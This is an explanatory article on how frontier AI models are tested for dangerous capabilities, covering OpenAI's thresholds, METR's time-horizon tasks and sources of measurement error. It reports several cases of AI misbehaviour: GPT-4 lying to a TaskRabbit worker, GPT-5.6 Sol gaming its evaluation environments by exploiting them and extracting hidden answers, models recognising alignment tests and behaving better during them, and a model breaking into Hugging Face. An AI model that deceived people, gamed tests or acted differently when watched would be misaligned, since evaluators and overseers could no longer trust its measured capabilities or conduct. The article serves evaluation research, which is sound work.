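# Testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: METR's evaluations and the labs' red-teaming networks

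## What is tested, and by whom

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, either because someone misuses the model or because the model acts against its users' wishes. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers run many of these tests themselves, mostly before they release a model, and they also bring in outsiders. Some outsiders belong to independent organisations. The best known of these is METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Other outsiders are individual experts whom a developer recruits and briefs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a standing network of such experts in 2023.

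OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs the company's testing, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the familiar complaints about chatbots, such as biased answers or bad advice, fall well below that threshold, and OpenAI deals with them through other policies.

### The areas under test

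By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares these policies and identifies the three dangers they mention most often.

One dangerous capability tested is help with biological weapons, which many companies group with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The worry is that a model could coach someone through the laboratory work, more than that it knows the facts, many of which are public. Another is cyberattack, in which a model finds flaws in software and turns them into working intrusions, quickly and at scale. The last is automating AI research. This harms nobody directly, but OpenAI argues that a large speed-up could bring new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight practices could identify and contain them.

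Fewer companies have a policy on autonomous action outside human control. The plainest example is a model that copies itself across servers, runs its own operations and earns the money to keep going. OpenAI lists this as a "Research Category", meaning that the company studies it but does not yet hold models to a threshold, because it considers its account of how the harm would happen too immature. Google DeepMind's policy covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and harmful manipulation, while Cohere's concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Two companies that both report that a model stayed within their limits may therefore have checked for quite different risks.

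### From threat model to threshold

Each test is based on a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause which harm, and by what steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that model's tests and safeguards at release, outlines two for biology. In one, a novice tries to make a known pathogen, and in the other, an expert tries to make a novel one. OpenAI assumes that the novice would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries more about persistent probing than about a single answer that gets past the safeguards. The two scenarios need different tests because a model might be excellent at teaching laboratory work but poor at designing anything new. For cyberattack, OpenAI's scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial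 system.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Safeguards here are the refusal training, filters, monitors and account controls that should prevent harmful use. OpenAI has two thresholds. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it opens a new route with no ready precedent. The company defines both for each of the three areas it tracks:

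| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal |
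| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model with High capability needs adequate security during development, and if that capability is in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

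Computers can't score these definitions directly, so OpenAI tests for proxies. Before release, every model that the framework covers goes through automated evaluations. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. One of the newer biology tests, for example, measures how well a model predicts the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI set the threshold at an error score of 9.40, drawing on a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described the choice as difficult. Lower scores mean better predictions, so Astra's score of 13.13 did not meet the threshold.

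Staff compile such results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming, laboratory studies or an evaluation by an outside organisation. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group receives a second report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI promises to bring in outside testers where it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

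A low score is less conclusive than a high one. The evaluations should approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI runs them at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software (the harness), on a version that hardly ever refuses. Even so, the company treats the result of any single attempt at elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

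### The first model at "Critical"

For more than a year, nobody outside OpenAI could see how the upper threshold would work in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and two days later it released Astra with safeguards that it judged sufficient.

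OpenAI could not base that decision on automated tests alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data. Expert-led trials were more informative. OpenAI staff gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but withheld hints. The model found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the production defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold's wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", could have supported either decision, and OpenAI took the more cautious one.

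OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company would halt further development at Critical until it had specified safeguards of a matching standard, and that it expected to update the document before any model got that far. Its actual response was more of a slowdown than a halt. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back its largest training run for longer and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. The test result did trigger safeguards, but OpenAI worked out much of what they should be after it had the result.

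Other companies' policies also leave them discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The policies often use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. The criteria are strict for a young field, and the study measures what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't fully explain the low scores.

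The wording of these frameworks has begun to matter legally. Developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a breach.

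### Four kinds of outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes between kinds of outside testing. This is more useful than calling all of it "red teaming", as people often do, because each kind is used to answer a different question.

In an *independent evaluation*, an outside team uses its own methods and draws its own conclusions about what a model can do. One example is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Another is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

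In a *methodology review*, outsiders examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a pair of models released for anyone to download and modify. To find out whether a malicious user could retrain them to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, the company tried to do so itself. Few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI instead shared its methods and test runs with reviewers, including METR, over several weeks, changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations, and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Reviewers can catch a badly designed test this way, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its guidance on third-party assessment that they cannot catch errors that only show up when someone runs the test.

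In *expert probing*, specialists use a model on tasks from their own field and rate how much it helps. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, and asked them to work through biological scenarios they devised themselves. The experts then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This method draws on practical knowledge that a fixed set of questions misses. But no novice takes part, so the score for novices is an expert's estimate.

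In this account, OpenAI uses *red teaming* only for stress-testing particular safeguards and gathering material for new evaluations. Red teamers test whether harmful help can get past a model's protections, while capability evaluations measure whether the model can give such help at all. A very capable model may have strong filters, and one that refuses nothing may know too little to be dangerous, so the two results can differ.

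OpenAI has not always used the term this way. When it launched its network in 2023, it counted the evaluation of "possibly harmful capabilities" as part of red teaming, and the 2025 framework lists expert red teaming as a way to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Updates* use the same term for three-week exercises in which METR staff attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents, so readers can infer little from the term alone about what the testers did.

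The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work by purpose. An assessor may confirm a developer's findings, challenge them with different methods, or supply skills and labour that the developer lacks. The forum says the third kind is less about evaluating safety claims. Much expert probing seems closest to that kind, which is a reason not to treat the participation of outside experts as an independent verdict on a model's safety.

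### The testers

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. It announced in September 2023 that it would separate, and on 4 December it became a standalone nonprofit under its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. At first it mostly measured what agents can do on a computer. It has since moved on to studying whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain them. In 2026 it evaluated models before release, reviewed developers' risk reports and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR also introduced the idea of the frontier safety policy in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September.

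OpenAI used outside red teamers for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, and later for GPT-4. In September 2023 it replaced one-off recruitment with a Red Teaming Network and put out an open call for members. It sought people from fields including chemistry, child safety, law and linguistics, and did not require experience with AI. Members could give as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI chose whom to call on for each project. It described the network as a complement to third-party audits.

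Several specialist organisations work alongside these two. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests models for relevant knowledge and skills, and Irregular does the same for offensive hacking. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own and may hide its abilities from testers. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models, and both work with OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI began "embedded assessments", in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models and safeguards on site.

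These testers produce timed scores, expert ratings, working exploits and critiques of a company's reasoning. What does each show about how dangerous a model is? How far can a reader rely on it when the developer controls the model, much of the information and often whether the results can be published?

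## METR's timed tasks for autonomous agents

### The GPT-4 replication test

METR's timed tasks grew out of a cruder test of GPT-4. In early 2023, before releasing the model, OpenAI gave early versions to ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. ARC Evals wanted to know whether GPT-4 could sustain itself without human help by acquiring money and computing power, copying itself to new servers and making itself harder to shut down.

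According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023), ARC Evals placed the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers then examined whether this program could earn more money and spread, starting with a rented server, a little cash and an account with a language model provider. They broke the question into smaller tasks for the model to try: phishing a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, making plans that took account of its own vulnerabilities, hiding its traces, and hiring people online for small jobs.

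The best-known episode came from the hiring task. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this, then claimed to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 had more help than many retellings suggest, since a researcher proposed TaskRabbit and operated the website for it. The episode shows that GPT-4 could lie convincingly in the middle of a task, but it is weak evidence that the model could have carried out the whole plan alone.

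ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. However, the experiments were preliminary, and the testers used versions that differed from the one OpenAI released. They also did no fine-tuning (extra training) for the tasks, which might have improved the model's performance. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both the final model and fine-tuning. Later in 2023, ARC Evals reported a larger trial of four agents, built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks. The agents completed only the easiest ones.

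### From pass or fail to a scale

A pass/fail test like this gives little warning that the next model might pass, because a model that fails at the last step gets the same "no" as one that fails at the first. The result can also depend on a single obstacle. An agent that can't use a web browser today may be able to next month because someone has written a better tool.

Ordinary benchmarks usually report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A score of 60% on one set of puzzles isn't comparable with 60% on another, and a developer can't tell from either score what work the model could do. METR needed tasks that ranged from trivial to very hard, and a common unit for their difficulty. It began collecting tasks early, offering a bounty in December 2023 for ideas, detailed specifications and working versions of hard tasks for agents.

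METR settled on human time as its unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the reasoning. Agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step, so longer tasks should be harder for them. The data strongly supported this, as the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people under four minutes, but less than a tenth of the time on those that took more than about four hours.

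### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by building tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its first suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a METR collection of tasks that take people from about a minute to more than a day, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that take around eight hours each. The other 66 were new and very short. In one of the shortest, the agent has to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. In a much longer one, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Every task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion, so a computer can score it.

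To measure how long each task takes people, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and resources as the agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

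To test the agent, METR connects the model to a harness and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. It then does six independent runs of each task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can produce. Automated monitors and human reviewers check the runs for cheating, which became a serious problem in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

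Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the agent's successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a task takes a human and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the predicted probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

The fit yields both $h$ and the slope $\beta$, which measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four to eight.

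Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On a two-hour task, its odds of success are even. Each doubling of the task's length divides those odds by $e$, about 2.7, and each halving multiplies them by the same amount. Its predicted success is therefore 73% on a one-hour task and 27% on a four-hour task. To find the 80% horizon, set the odds at four to one and solve for $t$:

$$t_{80} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

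With these numbers, the answer is about 46 minutes.

Real curves can be flatter than this one. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares these figures with those for earlier models. GPT-5's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed on roughly 66% of one-hour tasks and 39% of four-hour tasks, so task length alone was a fairly weak predictor of success. METR's breakdown of the runs is consistent with this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

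*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute that a task would take a human. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would always be just under a third of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. A likely reason is that some tasks of a given length are much harder for an agent than others.

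The relevant success rate depends on the threat. A 5% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can easily try an attack a hundred times, but a model trying to evade its developer's monitoring might get only one attempt. METR publishes the 50% and 80% figures because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many small jobs in a row does not lengthen a model's horizon, because METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

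### GPT-5 and three ways to lose control

METR used the measure as part of a wider risk assessment when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. It considered three threat models, in which GPT-5 could greatly speed up AI's own improvement, replicate and operate outside human control, or sabotage an AI laboratory. The replication scenario is close to the one ARC Evals had tested on GPT-4. METR concluded on 7 August 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by any of these routes, but warned that capabilities were still rising quickly and that models showed increasing awareness of being evaluated.

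The time horizon supports this conclusion by suggesting that GPT-5 could not carry out the long projects these threats require. Automating a research programme or running a hidden operation would involve projects of weeks or months, and GPT-5 failed about half the tasks that took people a little over two hours. METR's confidence interval ran from 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a working day, so the estimate could be much too low without changing the conclusion.

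METR's argument fails if GPT-5 deliberately underperformed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for this. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR determine that strategic underperformance was unlikely, though it also found many cases of cheating. METR's conclusion also rested partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which gave information only OpenAI could provide and made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

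### Longer horizons, wider intervals

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives revised estimates for 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. The revised figure lay within the original interval, but the change shows how much a single estimate depends on the tasks.

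The first four rows below come from that revision, and METR measured the other two models later in 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| OpenAI o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
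| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs from its data, refitting the curve each time and checking how much the result changes. The result varied greatly for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) explains that the suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the model could solve most of it. Cotra counts 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

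METR needs many tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The newsletter Understanding AI compares this to bracketing the model between what it can and can't do. Without enough failures, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. It is also sensitive to the fitting method. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a mistake in its analysis.

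When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above that level were unreliable. The model's result of "at least 16 hours" is best read as meaning that it had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. The table therefore can't be used to determine whether Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, or by how much.

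METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, that frontier models could already complete many of them, and that METR was building longer ones. This work is slow and expensive because timing a week-long task means paying skilled people for a week, and some of them will fail. Even in the enlarged suite, METR relied on estimates of human completion time for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

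### How fast the horizon is growing

Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. Later measurements supported the speed-up. The January 2026 suite gave a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's most recent estimate, from November 2026, as about 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little over threefold each year at a seven-month doubling time and about tenfold at 3.6 months.

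Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one, which lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised those for newer models. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably measure a slightly different trend.

METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a few people or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from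 5 to 28 hours. METR's averages also include only people who finished, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend itself could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the logistic formula's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Thirty-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed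 through the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o3, so METR's chart may exaggerate progress in those years. The objection applies less to the growth since then, which took place on longer tasks.

The evidence that time horizons are growing rapidly is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon. This is a problem for a safety decision about one model, because the developer needs to know how capable that model is now.

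### Judging models beyond the end of the ruler

In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5, then unreleased, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but couldn't establish one (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success and give weight to the wrong information.

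This argument is weaker than the one METR had for GPT-5, which rested on a number well below the level of concern. This one rests on flaws that experienced evaluators had noticed and that seemed serious enough to matter, along with a little additional evidence from Anthropic that pointed the same way.

By September METR was relying even less on its own tests. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests played a supporting role. They included Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. For Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, METR (2026) used five tasks, including the speedrun and a set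 of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality.

In its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those whose results can be readily checked. It considered full automation of AI research unlikely but expressed uncertainty. That same month, METR addressed the question more directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by studying how much AI was speeding up work inside the company.

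### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's evaluation of public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. To extend the range of its measurements, METR used a new suite that includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

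The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Astra's horizon is more than ten times the revised figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released little more than a year earlier. As before, though, most of the human times in the suite are estimates, which makes the new figure less reliable.

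METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers score the design by whether it would be useful to them. This is a good test of research ability because they know the subject and would benefit from a good design. The task also resembles the work an AI system would have to do to automate research, where choosing what to measure can be harder than writing the code.

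None of the AI-designed evaluations was good enough for METR to use, but its ratings of the models had improved. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar", and it now rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a harsher verdict that METR's employees considered no AI-designed evaluation useful. The rating and the verdict are hard to fully reconcile, but the most natural reading is that the best designs came close to being worth using.

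In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. No program can check whether a score is right, so human ratings have to serve as the standard. Where raters disagree, a model could lose marks for a defensible answer.

Reinforcement learning may explain the contrast between the two kinds of task. Developers use it to improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It's harder to reward a good choice of research direction when nobody will know for months whether it was good. If so, METR's original suite tested models in the areas where their training was strongest. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* made the same point in 2025.

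The update can't show how quickly models are catching up on judgement, because METR has only a few tasks that test it. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

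### Work that is hard to score

Other evidence suggests that the gap extends well beyond METR's few judgement tasks. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Code can pass every automated test and still be unfit to use, for instance because it is badly documented or doesn't suit the rest of the project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

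In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, tries to quantify the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

These ratios probably overstate the error in METR's measurements. Naam compares the company data with horizons projected from a separate index of model ability, rather than horizons METR measured directly. METR also times contractors who come to each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would. An employee who knows the project may finish the same job in a fraction of the time, so the same AI work counts as a shorter task when timed against the employee. Still, OpenAI also reported that its models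 perform worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. A week-long horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand a model a week of an employee's work.

### Harm and willingness to act

The timed tasks are also less directly related to harm than the earlier replication tests were. ARC Evals had asked GPT-4 to do things a rogue model might need to do, such as deceive a stranger or hide its traces. A typical task in the newer suite involves ordinary technical work, with no opponent trying to stop the agent and no lasting consequences if it fails. It takes a separate argument to show that an agent able to do such work could also keep a covert operation going while defenders looked for it.

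Failure on METR's timed tasks is stronger evidence that a model can't act dangerously on its own than success is evidence that it can. A model that can't debug a program for two hours is unlikely to run a secret server network for a month. But running one also takes many abilities that METR's chart doesn't measure, so a model that can debug for a week may still be unable to do it. The chart also doesn't measure whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, which depends on biological knowledge and teaching as much as on the ability to complete long tasks.

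A time horizon also doesn't show what a model would choose to do, because METR instructs the agent to complete a task and records whether it succeeds. An obedient model and one with hostile aims could have the same horizon. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) therefore separates capability from propensity, the likelihood that a model would take catastrophic actions in practice, and describes early work on measuring propensity.

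The simpler part of that work is sampling a model's behaviour in many situations. The harder part is that models can typically tell when they are being tested, and can and do behave better as a result. METR has considered building highly realistic simulations, but doesn't know whether this is feasible. In research published in METR's *Notes* in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If a model can recognise an alignment test, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it would act if it had a real opportunity to misbehave.

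## What can make a capability score wrong

A capability score can be wrong even though a model either solves a task or doesn't. A model can earn points without the ability that the test should measure, or have the ability and not show it. The second error is usually more dangerous, since it could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists five hazards: cheating, contamination by leaked answers, refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenAI also warns that a harness can be too weak, or a budget too small, to draw out what a model can do. It recommends that testers check samples of the model's work for these problems in every assessment and publish how any they find affected the score.

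### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't get a usable number. In a post that OpenAI had to approve, METR reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested on its ReAct harness.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

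A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to an agent's successes and failures, so METR had to decide how to count these runs. It tried three ways with the same data:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

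METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do and puts the estimate well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to the equivalent of more than five years of full-time work.

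The choice of method also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The most generous method puts it far ahead of both.

METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The conclusion is plausible, but the argument is weaker than a measurement would have been, because the scores came from the developer and a single model could have jumped ahead of the trend.

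OpenAI's own tests give the conclusion some further support. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below even the High threshold for self-improvement. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult ones. A model that could run AI research by itself should have solved more of them.

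A measurement can still be useful when a model cheats. GPT-5.4's results initially implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from cheating, and METR's corrected estimate was about 6 hours. That correction is large, but much smaller than the 24-fold difference between the lowest and highest estimates for Sol. OpenAI uses the case to argue that reports should explain which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision.

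The reason Sol cheated so much is uncertain. METR thinks the harness's prompts, the exact wording of the tasks and the model's own tendencies can all affect the rate. OpenAI suspects that training made Sol more persistent, so it sometimes broke the rules to keep pursuing a task. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw no such increase in its own hacking tests, where Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that cheating won't distort the score on another.

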